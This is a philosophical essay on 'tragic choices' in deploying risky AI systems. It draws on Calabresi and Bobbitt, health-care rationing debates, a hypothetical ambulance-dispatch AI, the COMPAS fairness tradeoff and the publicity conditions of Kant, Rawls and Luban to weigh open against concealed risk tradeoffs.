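# Tragic Choices in AI Deployment: Open and Concealed Risk Tradeoffs

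## What a tragic choice is

A tragic choice, in law and philosophy, is a decision in which every option sacrifices something society believes should never be sacrificed, such as a human life or the equal treatment of citizens. The phrase comes from *Tragic Choices* (1978), in which the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies allocate goods that people die without, such as time on a kidney dialysis machine. Deploying a risky AI system can be a tragic choice. The system helps some people and harms others, but if its makers withhold it, the people it would have helped bear the loss instead. Governments, hospitals and armies faced tragic choices long before AI, and they made some openly and concealed others.

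Most decisions about who gets what are routine tradeoffs. Societies let the market distribute watches and cars, for example, and few people object that the rich get better ones. In *Liver Transplantation in Massachusetts* (1986), Havighurst and King describe a choice as tragic when its opportunity cost, meaning whatever one gives up by making it, includes "a highly visible possibility of a lost life". Visibility matters because a tragic choice can be mistaken for a routine one when the possible loss of life is hidden.

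### How much, and for whom

Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish two kinds of decisions, which they call "determinations". A first-order decision sets how much of the scarce good there will be, and a second-order decision sets who gets it. A health ministry that pays for 500 dialysis machines makes a first-order decision, and a hospital committee that ranks the waiting patients makes a second-order one. People tend to argue about the ranking and forget that someone also chose the number of machines.

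Some limits are natural, but society sets many others. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that scarcity often exists because society is "not prepared to forgo other goods and benefits" on the scale that would end it (quoted in Locock, 1998, *Explicit Rationing within the NHS Quasi-Market*, a thesis on Britain's health service). Doing nothing about a shortage is therefore also a choice, as Tejani (2024) stresses in *Calabresi's invite*, his reading of *Tragic Choices*.

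In road safety, for example, a government decides how much to spend on safer roads, and a bigger budget would prevent some crashes. Chance then determines who dies, which is the second-order question. Because each death looks like bad luck, caused by a patch of ice or a driver who glanced away, few people look back at the budget.

Calabresi later turned the point into a story for his students. An evil deity offers society a gift that will make life more pleasant, and asks in return for a thousand young people a year, whom it will choose at random and kill horribly. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints the passage, in which almost all the students refuse and are shocked by the question itself. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which by his figure killed some 55,000 people a year. One could answer that drivers accept some of the risk themselves, though pedestrians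 mostly don't, and that cars carry people to hospital. Calabresi anticipates the last reply by first stipulating that the gift cannot save lives, then dropping that restriction. His road-safety example undermines the easiest answer, that nobody *decides* on road deaths.

### Four methods, and why none of them lasts

Calabresi and Bobbitt identify four ways of allocating a scarce good. A market gives it to those willing and able to pay. An accountable political process leaves the decision to officials who must answer for the result, as in wartime rationing. A lottery allocates it by chance. Custom, the hardest of the four to define, involves almost no process, because practice settles into a pattern without anyone explicitly choosing who receives the good. Their example is childbearing, where societies drift towards an accepted level without issuing permits. Locock adds that market forces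 complicate this example because they also affect how many children people can afford.

A society can use different methods at the two levels. In road safety, for example, the political process sets the budget and chance determines who dies. This lets people limit what they spend on saving lives without ever having to say that one person's life matters less than another's. Limiting spending and valuing lives equally would conflict if one body applied both principles at once.

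Each method of allocation violates some value. A market in dialysis lets the rich buy treatment while the poor die, which a society that believes in equality finds hard to accept. Even a market that worked perfectly would carry what Calabresi and Bobbitt call the "cost of costing", the moral discomfort of pricing treatment at all. In his oral history, cited in Tani (2023), *Guido Calabresi and the "Economic Style," Part 3*, Calabresi explains that people sometimes need to affirm to one another that life is a "pearl beyond price". A lottery avoids both pricing and favouritism, but it may give a kidney to someone who will die within months. Officials can weigh need and prospects, but then everyone can see them ranking human beings.

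Societies therefore adopt one method until the value it neglects becomes conspicuous, then switch to another that neglects something else. Kidney allocation in the United States is a small-scale example. Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013) describe a national committee that spent almost a decade trying to revise a system based largely on first come, first served. The queue treated patients equally, but the reformers wanted kidneys to go where they would last longer. Hoffmaster and Hooker attribute two goals to Calabresi and Bobbitt, to limit tragedy and to handle whatever tragedy remains in the least offensive way. Efficiency serves the first goal and equality the second, but no policy fully achieves both. Hoffmaster and Hooker therefore consider swinging between efficiency and equality over the years a rational compromise.

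That may be too generous, because a theory on which societies shift towards equality and then away from it fits almost any history, so the kidney case supports it only weakly. Kirkus Reviews' 1978 review of *Tragic Choices* complained instead that the book has no theoretical framework for the tensions it describes and never asks, as the social critic Ivan Illich did, whether a society should refuse some technologies because they create new scarcities. Dialysis, for example, became scarce only once it had been invented. With AI this is a practical question, since one possible first-order decision is not to build or release the system.

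### Identified lives, statistical lives and the right to decide

In 1982 Jamie Fiske, an infant in Massachusetts, was dying of liver disease. Her father appealed nationally for an organ and money, and that November surgeons at the University of Minnesota gave her a transplant. She was an identified life, a particular person visibly in danger. A statistical life is one that is expected to be lost in a population, without anyone knowing whose it will be. Governments commonly spend far more to save an identified life than a statistical one, and bioethicists call the sense of duty behind this the rule of rescue.

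The state then appointed a task force on liver transplants, which estimated an average cost of $238,800 for each patient who survived a year. It recommended that hospitals pay for the operations within their existing spending ceilings, so each transplant would take money from other services or from any surplus the hospital had. Some of the patients who used those services would presumably have been worse off, and a few might have died, but newspapers could not identify them or print their photographs. Havighurst and King remark that these statistical lives were absent from the whole drama. The asymmetry persists after the decision, because the people who die can be named but those whose deaths a policy prevented never can be.

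The task force declined to answer the biggest question in its brief, whether society should support liver transplants at all. It declared itself "not legitimately constituted to render these views on behalf of society". Most of its members were scientists, and they asked the state to appoint a more representative body. They were concerned about legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to decide and be obeyed. Legitimacy differs from public acceptance, which is whether people regard a decision as rightful and can be measured with surveys and experiments. A decision can have either one without the other. People moved by the Fiske case might have welcomed a ruling from the scientists, but that would not have given the scientists any authority. An elected legislature could have rightfully refused the money and still infuriated the public.

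An AI company may find that its customers accept a product's risks. That finding does not establish who, if anyone, entitled the company to impose those risks on people who never bought the product.

### Difficult decisions, dirty hands and the tragic question

Many hard decisions are not tragic. An engineer who must choose between two bridge designs on inconclusive load tests has a difficult decision, but once better tests show which design is sound, the engineer can choose it without wronging anyone.

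Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that deciding cannot resolve, so that any decision leaves a moral "taint". He draws on the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams. Tessman distinguishes conflicts in which one obligation overrides the other from true dilemmas, in which neither does. Danaher gives the example of a doctor with two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and only enough time and resources to save one.

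Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a dilemma. One argument is that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The doctor cannot save both patients, so the doctor has no duty to save both. Another argument is that if saving the younger patient yields more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health), then the doctor's only duty is to save that patient. Danaher replies that the conflict still feels real to someone who accepts the argument. For example, someone who gives to a deworming charity because it does more good per dollar still thinks about the homeless people nearby.

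This reply is weak on its own, since a person can feel guilty without being guilty. But Calabresi and Bobbitt's idea doesn't depend on it. Their idea requires only that people profess certain values as absolute and then face situations where every option violates one of them. That could happen even if there were no true moral dilemmas.

Tragic choices are closely related to the problem of dirty hands. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, popularized the phrase in a 1973 essay about politicians who do wrong in order to do good. In one of his cases, a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where the bombs are. Walzer thinks the order may be right and the leader still guilty for giving it. He is writing about a single officeholder who knowingly breaks a moral rule. A tragic choice need not involve either, since a road-safety budget can pass by a proper vote,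 without anyone breaking a rule, and still leave people to die who could have been saved.

Martha Nussbaum's *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) offers the most useful test for sorting these cases, which is to separate two questions about a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. The engineer has such an option, so the decision is difficult but not tragic. A choice is tragic when every option involves serious moral wrongdoing, even if it is clear which one is best.

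Nussbaum argues that cost-benefit analysis helps answer the obvious question of which option is best, but not the tragic question of whether any option is free of serious wrong. Worse, it often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one. Even if the best option stays the same, she thinks the tragic question is useful because people who notice that every option involved serious wrong start to think about how to arrange society so that the situation comes up less often. This is a good reason to ask the question, though it makes the value of asking depend on whether anyone acts on the answer.

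### The two levels in an AI system

With AI, the first-order decision is how much risk to accept for how much benefit. It covers whether to release a system, how much to test it first, and what safeguards to include. The second-order decision is who bears the risk. Danaher mentions the familiar puzzle of whether to program a driverless car in an unavoidable crash to sacrifice its passengers or to hit one group of pedestrians or another, which is a second-order question. The first-order question is how many crashes to tolerate when allowing the cars on the road, and it affects many more people.

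In a hypothetical case, an AI system sorts emergency calls for a national ambulance service. Each year it would catch strokes and heart attacks that human dispatchers miss, preventing 100 deaths. It would also rank some urgent calls too low, and 30 other people would die each year who would have lived with human dispatchers. The developer can release the system today, or first spend a year on testing that would cut those 30 deaths a year to 10.

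Releasing the system today saves a net 70 lives a year. Delaying it for a year of testing gives up the first year's 70 but then saves a net 90 a year, 20 more than releasing today. The delay therefore breaks even once the system has run for 70 / 20 = 3.5 years, or 4.5 years from today. In general, if the system prevents B deaths a year and causes H, and a year of testing cuts H to h, the break-even running time is (B − H) / (H − h) years.

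| Years from today | Release now: prevented / caused / net | Delay one year: prevented / caused / net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 30 / 70 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 300 / 90 / 210 | 200 / 20 / 180 |
| 5 | 500 / 150 / 350 | 400 / 40 / 360 |
| 10 | 1,000 / 300 / 700 | 900 / 90 / 810 |

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If testing cut the 30 only to 20, the break-even time would double to seven years. If a successor replaced the system after three years, the delay would lead to more deaths overall, unless the lessons from testing carried over to the successor. Developers replace AI systems quickly, so the case for delay may depend mostly on whether those lessons carry over.

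Over ten years, the delay saves 110 more lives than it loses, but it changes who dies. It spares 210 callers whom the untested system would have killed, and it loses 100 whom that system would have saved in its first year. Those 100 gain nothing from the others being spared. It also matters who the people in each group are. Hackney (2014), in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, quotes Calabresi's view that extra life-years for the very rich, bought by shortening the lives of the very poor, are "not a gain" even when the total rises. If most of the 30 were people whose accents the system handled badly, the net figure of 70 would not be enough to decide whether to release it.

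The choice here is tragic if every option involves a serious wrong, and people who agree on the numbers can disagree about whether that is so. Someone who thinks that killing is much worse than letting die may say the choice isn't tragic, because the consequences of delay, though terrible, are nobody's wrongdoing. Someone who thinks an ambulance service owes its callers whatever help it can give will say it is tragic, because a year's delay abandons 100 of them.

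The 30 victims of release would also be easier to identify than the 100 victims of delay. There would be recordings of their calls and relatives who could sue, while the 100 would look like ordinary stroke patients. A developer who feared blame would have a reason to wait even if waiting led to more deaths, and one who wanted revenue would have a reason to release even if waiting would save lives.

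### Two cases that strain the definition

Suppose the testing takes a year only because the developer employs so few testers, and four times as many would finish in three months. The delay would then lead to a net loss of 17.5 lives instead of 70, and the testing would make up for that loss in under eleven months of the system running. Since spending more on testers would remove most of the dilemma, the choice may have been a result of underspending rather than a tragic one.

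Whether a choice is tragic depends on who is deciding. A hospital committee with ten patients and six machines faces a tragic choice, even if the people who bought only six should have bought more. For those who set the budget, it depends on what else the money would have done. Under Massachusetts's spending ceilings, money for liver transplants could come out of other patients' care, so the budget decision was tragic too. If a developer could have paid for testers out of its advertising budget, then it had an option free from serious wrong and didn't take it. It made a taboo tradeoff by exchanging lives for money, and calling that choice tragic would excuse the developer. Calabresi and Bobbitt are still right that no society can spend without limit on every danger at once, so some scarcity would remain even with a generous budget. But that applies to the budget as a whole and doesn't justify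 every item in it.

The other awkward case is a harm that no one can trace to a decision. The 30 deaths might show up only in the annual statistics, because every caller was gravely ill and no doctor could say which of them would have lived with a faster ambulance. Learning systems make such harms even harder to trace, because their designers do not fix in advance what the systems will do. Danaher reviews the resulting "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can properly give an account of the harm, take the blame for it or pay for it. These gaps can make it seem that nobody chose anything.

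If the developer released the system expecting about 30 such deaths, it chose to accept them. Investigators cannot link any single death to the release, but they can link the total to it, and a first-order decision sets the total. If nobody knew about the deaths and nobody could reasonably have found out, they were a misfortune until the annual figures arrived. After that, leaving the system running is a choice. The definition therefore requires a decision-maker who can change the outcome and who knows about it or could reasonably find out. Without "could reasonably find out", a developer could avoid every tragic choice by not collecting the figures.

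Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. This argument has some appeal for a doctor who must quickly decide which of two patients gets the ventilator, but much less for the people who chose the machine, set its error rate and signed the contract, since they could have taken as long as they liked to decide.

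## How a tradeoff is concealed, and the case for concealing it

A concealed tradeoff is a sacrifice of one value for another that the people affected cannot recognise as a decision, because of how someone made or described it. Suppose the ambulance service in the earlier example, whose emergency-call system prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 30, tells the public only that it has modernised its call handling. The announcement is true, and perhaps nobody meant to mislead, but callers could not work out from it that the people who approved the system had accepted those 30 deaths.

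An undisclosed harm is not a concealed tradeoff if nobody could reasonably have found out about it, because there was no decision to hide. Honest uncertainty isn't concealment either. A developer might announce that its system will probably kill between 10 and 60 callers a year and that it can't yet narrow the range. Callers then know roughly what risk they face. But the announcement is dishonest if the developer privately expects 50 deaths, or treats the uncertainty as a reason to count the deaths as zero.

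Confidentiality is harder to distinguish from concealment, because both involve withholding information on purpose. A developer has good reason not to publish recordings of dying callers, or the exact phrases that would trick the system into sending an ambulance at once. But it can still tell callers that a tradeoff exists, roughly how large it is and who made it, and let an outside inspector check the rest. A developer that withholds those things too is concealing the tradeoff.

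### Five ways to hide a tradeoff

The simplest way to conceal a tradeoff is to keep it secret. The ambulance system's developer might estimate the 30 deaths in a report that its contract forbids anyone to publish. Secrecy is easier to keep with AI than with most products, according to Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*. The law protects software as a trade secret, and many systems treat each person differently, so people can't easily compare their treatment with anyone else's. Someone who never sees a job advert, for example, can't tell who did. Developers can learn more because they can test their own systems. Orwat and colleagues point out that AI seems mysterious partly because people have put little effort into understanding it.

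Absolute language hides a tradeoff without keeping anything secret. When a company calls its system "safe", it usually means that the remaining risk is below a level somebody found acceptable, but many listeners take it to mean that nobody will be hurt. The ambulance developer could call its system safe in the first sense while expecting 30 deaths a year. Engineers routinely use the word this way and mean no harm, but it leaves out both the level and who set it, so listeners don't know there is anything to object to.

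A value judgment can also pass for a technical finding. Risk regulation requires companies to assess and reduce a technology's risks, mostly before anyone is harmed. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) warns that it can "cloak what are really policy decisions as technical decisions". Suppose an auditor reports that the ambulance system passed because it ranks fewer than 3% of urgent calls too low. Engineers can measure the rate, but whether 3% is tolerable is a policy decision. Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count. The error rate may leave out callers who hang up because the system can't understand their accent.

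Kaminski describes at least four models of risk assessment. One treats it as a form of democratic oversight, as in the American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. An assessment conceals much less when the public can see the risk threshold and argue about it.

Officials can also split a decision among so many bodies that nobody seems to have made it. Orwat and colleagues found this in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The proposal sorted AI systems into four risk categories, let most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance, and gave national authorities the job of supervising them. Somebody still had to choose what fairness means, which metric measures it, how to balance it against other values and how much unfairness to accept. Orwat and colleagues argue that the proposal scattered these choices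 among different actors and so risked a lack of democratic legitimacy. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 after many changes, so the details of their criticism apply to the draft. But the problem is general, because a company can say it followed the standard, the committee that wrote the standard can say it only specified a metric, and the regulator can say it only checked the paperwork.

The last way is to let the tradeoff happen by default. An ambulance service might try the system for six months under a contract that renews automatically. The human dispatchers find other jobs, and after two years there is no one to go back to, though nobody decided to accept 30 deaths a year. Kaminski thinks risk regulation encourages this, because regulators who use it typically assume that people will adopt the technology and that a regulator's job is to fix it.

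In health care, defaults have concealed tradeoffs for much longer. Prospect's *Rationing health care* describes how Britain's National Health Service (NHS) moved to fixed budgets for its hospital authorities. These budgets at first followed patterns from before the NHS existed, which favoured better-off areas. Officials could give poorer districts less just by repeating last year's budget. The market later became another default. Pollock (1995) wrote that Britain rationed care by letting the NHS's new internal market determine who got treatment.

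### The argument for concealment

It is tempting to treat all of this as misconduct, but some thoughtful people have defended concealment, or something close to it. Their argument has five premises:

1. The sacrifice is unavoidable.
2. Society holds values that it cannot all honour at once.
3. An open decision publicly denies one of those values.
4. The denial does damage of its own, on top of the original loss.
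5. Concealment avoids that damage, and it can last.

If all five premises are true, the same number of people die whether or not the tradeoff is hidden, but hiding it does less harm to everyone else. The last premise matters most, because if the concealment fails, the harm it was meant to prevent happens anyway and people also learn that someone deceived them.

People have argued about this most in health care. *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing* (2026) defines explicit rationing as limiting care through formal policies and guidelines. Implicit rationing leaves the limits to the judgment of doctors working within a budget, and its most personal form takes place at the bedside. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (2021) uses a definition in which a physician withholds a beneficial service "because of that service's cost to someone other than the patient". Implicit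 rationing isn't always concealed, since people on a waiting list know that there is a shortage. But a patient whose doctor says that nothing more would help, when a costly drug might, has no way of knowing that anyone made a choice.

David Mechanic, an American sociologist of medicine, defended implicit rationing in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995. He argued that no rule can anticipate how much patients differ. Two 75-year-olds with the same disease may have very different prospects, and one may want treatment far more than the other. Under an explicit rule, some people who care little will get treatment and others who care a great deal won't. Those refused then have every reason to fight the decision, and newspapers will help them. British health districts that tried to exclude even marginal services, such as tattoo removal and in vitro fertilisation, soon retreated from outright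 bans, while waiting lists caused less trouble. Mechanic concluded that explicit rationing of individual patients is politically unstable, and that it is better to let doctors muddle through.

Mechanic also described a lunch in 1961 with the head of a pioneering dialysis unit at the University of Washington, where community representatives helped decide who got the few places. During the lunch, word came that the state's senior senator wanted a friend treated. Before lunch was over, there was a plan to bypass the committee by admitting the friend as a research subject. Mechanic took this as evidence that the rich and powerful will always get around explicit criteria. But I expect they would do at least as well without criteria, and with no committee to bypass, there would be nothing for anyone to notice.

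Two years later the same journal published two papers on the question in one issue, as DT notes in *Explicit v. implicit rationing*. The British medical ethicist Len Doyal argued for explicit rationing, and the health economist Joanna Coast argued against it. Coast's case rests on two kinds of distress, which she discusses in a recorded talk, The Economics Network's *Possible disutility associated with explicit health care rationing* (2011). "Denial disutility" is what citizens feel when they have to take part in refusing someone care. "Deprivation disutility" is what patients feel on learning that a treatment exists but they can't have it because of its cost. Patients who believe that medicine has run out of options still suffer from the illness, but they are spared the distress of knowing they were refused treatment.

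David Orentlicher, an American physician and lawyer, came closest to defending outright disguise. *Moral Principles and Legal Practice* (Francis, 2002) reviews his book *Matters of Life and Death*, which offers what Orentlicher calls a tragic choices model. His example is the word "futile", which doctors use both for treatment that cannot work, such as an antibiotic for a virus, and for treatment that would cost too much for what it would achieve. Orentlicher considers several reasons for using the same word for both. One is to get round strict legal rules about ending treatment, but he thinks doctors mostly invoke futility where those rules are already loose. The reason he accepts is that society cannot bear to tell patients that it chose other people's care over their lives. He recognises that this is dishonest, but suggests that society may have implicitly authorised it, much as it authorises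 undercover policing.

### Does the argument hold?

Some people reject the first premise. In 1980 the American doctor Erich Loewy wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that cost has no place in a doctor's decisions, since society has money for "luxuries and baubles". Maynard and Bloor (1998) reply in *Our Certain Fate* that scarcity exists at any level of funding. In their example, therapy A costs £1,000 and gives a patient five healthy years, while therapy B costs £5,000 and gives ten. With £5,000, a doctor can give one patient ten healthy years or five patients five years each, 25 in total. Either way, someone goes without healthy years they could have had.

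Not every sacrifice is unavoidable just because some are, and concealment makes it much harder to find out which ones are. In 1987 a seven-year-old boy in Oregon, Coby Howard, needed a bone marrow transplant that the state's Medicaid programme, which insures poor people, had stopped covering earlier that year. His death made the decision visible. The state then planned to rank treatments in a public list and let legislators decide how far down the list it would pay. By covering fewer treatments, it could cover more than 400,000 people instead of 266,000. Some patients still lost out, but Oregon had changed how much care it provided and to whom. It might not have reopened the question if the boy's doctors had called his illness untreatable.

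The second premise is better supported, and for some AI systems there is a proof of it. Danaher describes the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that several American states used to predict whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the score wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable measures of fairness usually cannot all be met at once. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second would reoffend. A score flags three quarters of the reoffenders in each group, and three quarters of the people it flags in each group would reoffend.

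| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 125 | 50 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 25% | 6.25% |

The score treats the groups equally on two measures, but an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes, it is provably impossible to equalise all three measures. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, but that is no reason to hide the choice.

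On the third premise, experiments confirm that some statements of a tradeoff offend people badly. But the offence depends largely on what the decision-maker says. Telling a family "Your mother is not worth the money" denies that lives are equal, while saying "we have six machines for ten patients and will draw lots" affirms it. Not everyone takes an explicit limit as an insult, either. In *Rationing cancer treatment* (2018), a Norwegian interview study, all the participants, including oncologists, endorsed the ideal of setting priorities by explicit criteria but distrusted the centralised process that applied them.

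Coast's two disutilities are the best support for the fourth premise, and there is evidence that refusing people is unpleasant. *Saying no is no easy matter* (2005) reports that Norwegian family doctors found saying no face to face uncomfortable and in conflict with their other aims. But that discomfort is the doctors', and Doyal replies, as *Our Certain Fate* summarises it, that keeping the criteria from patients may make clinicians' lives easier without serving patients or taxpayers. Coast's later paper, *Citizens, their agents and health care rationing* (2001), gives this some support by describing a possible "system of equivocation" in which different groups collude to avoid the distress of denying care.

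The fourth premise also leaves out the damage that concealment does. A patient who doesn't know about the refusal can't appeal, get a second opinion, raise the money or vote against the budget. Mechanic concedes that under implicit rationing the knowledgeable and pushy tend to do better than the docile, and that doctors' social prejudices influence their medical judgments. He cites a British kidney specialist who thought having a job was a fair criterion for dialysis. Calabresi and Bobbitt, who described such subterfuges at length, counted honesty among the values that a tragic choice can sacrifice, so on their view hiding the choice adds another loss. They thought honesty let people see what they were accepting, and so gave them a chance to struggle against it.

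Francis rejects Orentlicher's claim that society has implicitly authorised the deception. Undercover policing arguably protects everyone, is subject to close monitoring and constitutional limits, and mostly deceives people who have done wrong. Patients whose care is rationed have done nothing wrong, and no comparable system monitors their doctors. Francis also worries that hidden rationing may worsen existing differences in access to care by race and income in the United States, since without public scrutiny nobody can be sure that it doesn't.

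The fifth premise looks weakest. Ham and Coulter (2001), in *Explicit and implicit rationing*, grant that politics may favour muddling through and evading responsibility, but they expect both to become harder as the public learns more about how health services make decisions. Evading responsibility is also a less flattering explanation of why concealment is popular, because concealment protects officials from blame whether or not it protects anyone's values. Owen-Smith, Coast and Donovan (2009), in *I can see where they're coming from*, list some of the pressures on concealment in Britain, including the internet, press interest and the creation of NICE, the body that judges which treatments the NHS should fund. Even Mechanic wrote that patients were bound to become more aware of how far some American doctors' earnings depended on meeting cost targets, and that their trust would fall sharply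 if they knew.

Explicit rationing doesn't always last either, which is a point in Mechanic's favor. Oregon's first list, in 1990, ranked 1,692 pairs of conditions and treatments with a cost-effectiveness formula, and later versions weakened the formula. By 1993 the measure of benefit was the change in a patient's chance of dying within five years, which leaves out quality of life. But people could see the list change and argue about it, whereas the public can't tell whether a change to a hidden rule made it better or worse.

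Mechanic's defence is also narrower than the five premises. He wanted explicit controls on overall financing and on the spread of expensive new technologies, and discretion only in decisions about individual patients. He was therefore defending implicit second-order decisions, while wanting important first-order ones made openly. Whether to release a risky AI system is a first-order decision. His main reason for discretion, that a doctor can respond to the particular patient, also applies poorly to software that uses the same decision rules for everyone. An AI system might become sensitive enough to individuals to meet that objection, but its developers would still have set the total risk in advance.

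### Handing the choice to a machine

Danaher doesn't defend secrecy, but he describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can convince themselves that it isn't tragic, make the choice and live with the consequences, or delegate it. He thinks each has costs. Self-deception spares people guilt and paralysis, but it tends to collapse when the conflict keeps coming back. Taking responsibility is admirable, but it invites others to punish people for dilemmas they didn't create. Delegation usually moves the burden onto someone else, as when Facebook's moderators look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

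Danaher argues that machines could take on tragic choices without the suffering these choices cause people, since present-day systems give no sign of it. But this relieves people only if they accept the resulting responsibility gap and don't trace the choice back to whoever delegated it.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation works this way. Adapting his argument, Danaher imagines hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments. They would have been responsible had they divided it themselves, so on this argument using a machine shouldn't excuse them. Danaher answers with Joseph Raz's theory of legal authority. Two farmers who can't agree how to split a field may take the dispute to an arbitrator. That choice can be blameless even if the arbitrator's division turns out badly, because the point of an arbitrator is to separate the two decisions. Danaher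 adds that nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a true dilemma.

One weakness of the comparison is that someone tells a machine what to aim for, while the farmers don't tell the arbitrator what counts as a fair division. Whoever sets the machine's objective decides cases like the following in advance. Suppose one ambulance is free and two people call, neither of whom will survive without it. The first is 80, has a 60% chance of surviving if the ambulance comes, and would then live about eight more years. The second is 30, has a 20% chance, and would live about 50 more. If the developer told the system to save as many lives as possible, it sends the ambulance to the older caller, because 0.6 is more than 0.2. If the developer told it to save as many years of life as possible, it sends the ambulance to the younger caller, because 0.2 × 50 = 10 expected years is more than 0.6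 × 8 = 4.8.

A developer could avoid writing down an objective like this by training the system on records of what human dispatchers did. Nobody would have written a rule about age, but someone would still have chosen those dispatchers as the model to copy. The system would probably reproduce their priorities, including any they would be embarrassed to state publicly.

Danaher acknowledges that algorithms can make tradeoffs more visible, since programmers often have to spell them out in code. But he argues that designers can also build systems that weigh many values without making clear how, and that this is sometimes preferable for tragic choices. He also wants people to debate openly, in advance, whether to delegate a tragic choice at all. It is hard to see how the managers could have both the open debate and the concealment. They would have to announce that they had picked a system whose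 treatment of the old and the young nobody could see, partly so that nobody would have to answer for it. People would ask how it would treat their own relatives. Anyone with access could then estimate how the system weighs age by testing it on invented pairs of callers who differ only in age.

Danaher's own safeguard makes this objection harder to answer. He says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral tradeoffs involved. The obvious way to gain that confidence is to run those tests, which show managers how the system weighs age. Managers who then approve the system also approve that weighting, and those who skip the tests have not met Danaher's condition. People do trust judges without knowing how they weigh every consideration, as Danaher could reply, but nobody can test a judge on ten thousand invented cases before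 the trial, and testing a machine that way is fairly easy.

The claim that nobody deserves blame for a true dilemma also does little to justify concealment. If it is right, the managers would be just as blameless if they published and explained their objective. The machine would protect them only from people who blame unfairly, and only until those people asked who set the objective. If the managers do deserve some blame, perhaps because they spent too little on ambulances, the machine helps them hide it. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering". Their example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when anti-Semitic categories turned up in its advertising tools, although it controlled the algorithms and profited from the adverts.

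Danaher answers that a truly tragic choice leaves nothing to launder, and that people should check whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. But they can't check without seeing the budget, the alternatives and the objective.

Some of the relief remains when the tradeoff is open. A dispatcher who follows a published objective hasn't personally chosen who waits, and callers' families can see that. Similarly, in Danaher's case of sailors drawing lots on a sinking raft, nobody has to pick the victim, even though everyone knows who suggested the lots. So a machine can spare the person on shift from choosing without hiding anything, but the people who set its objective get that kind of relief only if nobody examines their choice.

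Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people harmed by a delegated decision without making any individual liable. That might be a good way to treat the families of the 30 callers, but the fund's managers would have to know that those callers died because of how the system ranked them, which would require someone to have counted such deaths.

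## The demand that policies survive being made public

Hospital managers who bought a machine to hide how it weighs age would have trouble announcing their reason. Many philosophers treat such trouble as a sign that a policy is wrong. They defend a publicity condition, which requires that a decision-maker could openly state a policy and its reasons without defeating the policy or losing its justification. They disagree about whether anyone must actually make the statement, how detailed it has to be, and whether some good policies would fail the condition.

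### Kant, Rawls and Luban

The demand goes back to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule a person acts on, including its purpose. One of Kant's examples is a ruler who breaks treaties whenever the state's survival seems to depend on it. A ruler who announced this would find no allies. Kant concluded that the maxim was illegitimate because it works only if kept secret.

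Kant's test requires a ruler only to consider what would happen if the maxim became public, not to publish it. Kant recognised that passing the test proves little, because someone with overwhelming power can announce almost any plan and still carry it out. For example, a company that ran the country's only ambulance system could admit to many unpopular policies without losing callers.

A policy can fail this test and still be just. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave town, but the raid may be just. The police can pass by describing their policy more generally, as raiding suspects without warning. But almost any policy passes if its author describes it vaguely enough. Suppose judges secretly aim at social peace but let the public believe they aim at justice, because people obey rulings they think are just. The judges couldn't announce this, but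 they could announce that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when this serves the real goal better. Kant didn't specify how general the description should be. A reasonable rule is to be as specific as possible without revealing the particular fact that the secrecy protects, so the police would have to mention surprise raids but not the date.

The American legal philosopher David Luban offers another repair in "The Publicity Principle" (1996). He suggests that if a policy would fail once made public, this counts against it only if the cause of the failure rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Suspects who would flee an announced raid have no legitimate complaint against the police, but allies who would avoid a country that announced its plan to break a treaty do have one against that country. Someone still has to judge which complaints are legitimate,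 so the condition can't replace moral argument.

Luban also argues that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely. An official who only imagines the public's reaction can imagine a favourable one. Zinkin (2016) goes further and argues that Kant's own moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep one's maxims secret.

The American political philosopher John Rawls made actual knowledge part of the condition. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a system of rules is public when everyone who takes part knows the rules as well as if they had agreed to them, and knows that the others know them too. Rawls wanted people to be able to tell what the rules require and whether others are following them. Mutual knowledge also lets people act together. If every caller had read about the ambulance system's 30 deaths a year but believed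 that nobody else had, none would bother to call a public meeting.

Rawls was choosing principles for a society's basic institutions, so applying his condition to one company's product extends it beyond its original purpose. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it too strict even for justice. He pointed out that in wartime Britain everyone was supposed to "do his bit", though nobody could have stated exactly how much that was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's defenders can reply that clear public rules matter more as the burdens people must bear grow relative to the benefits. A caller whom the system kills gets no benefit in return, so the reply seems to apply to the ambulance case.

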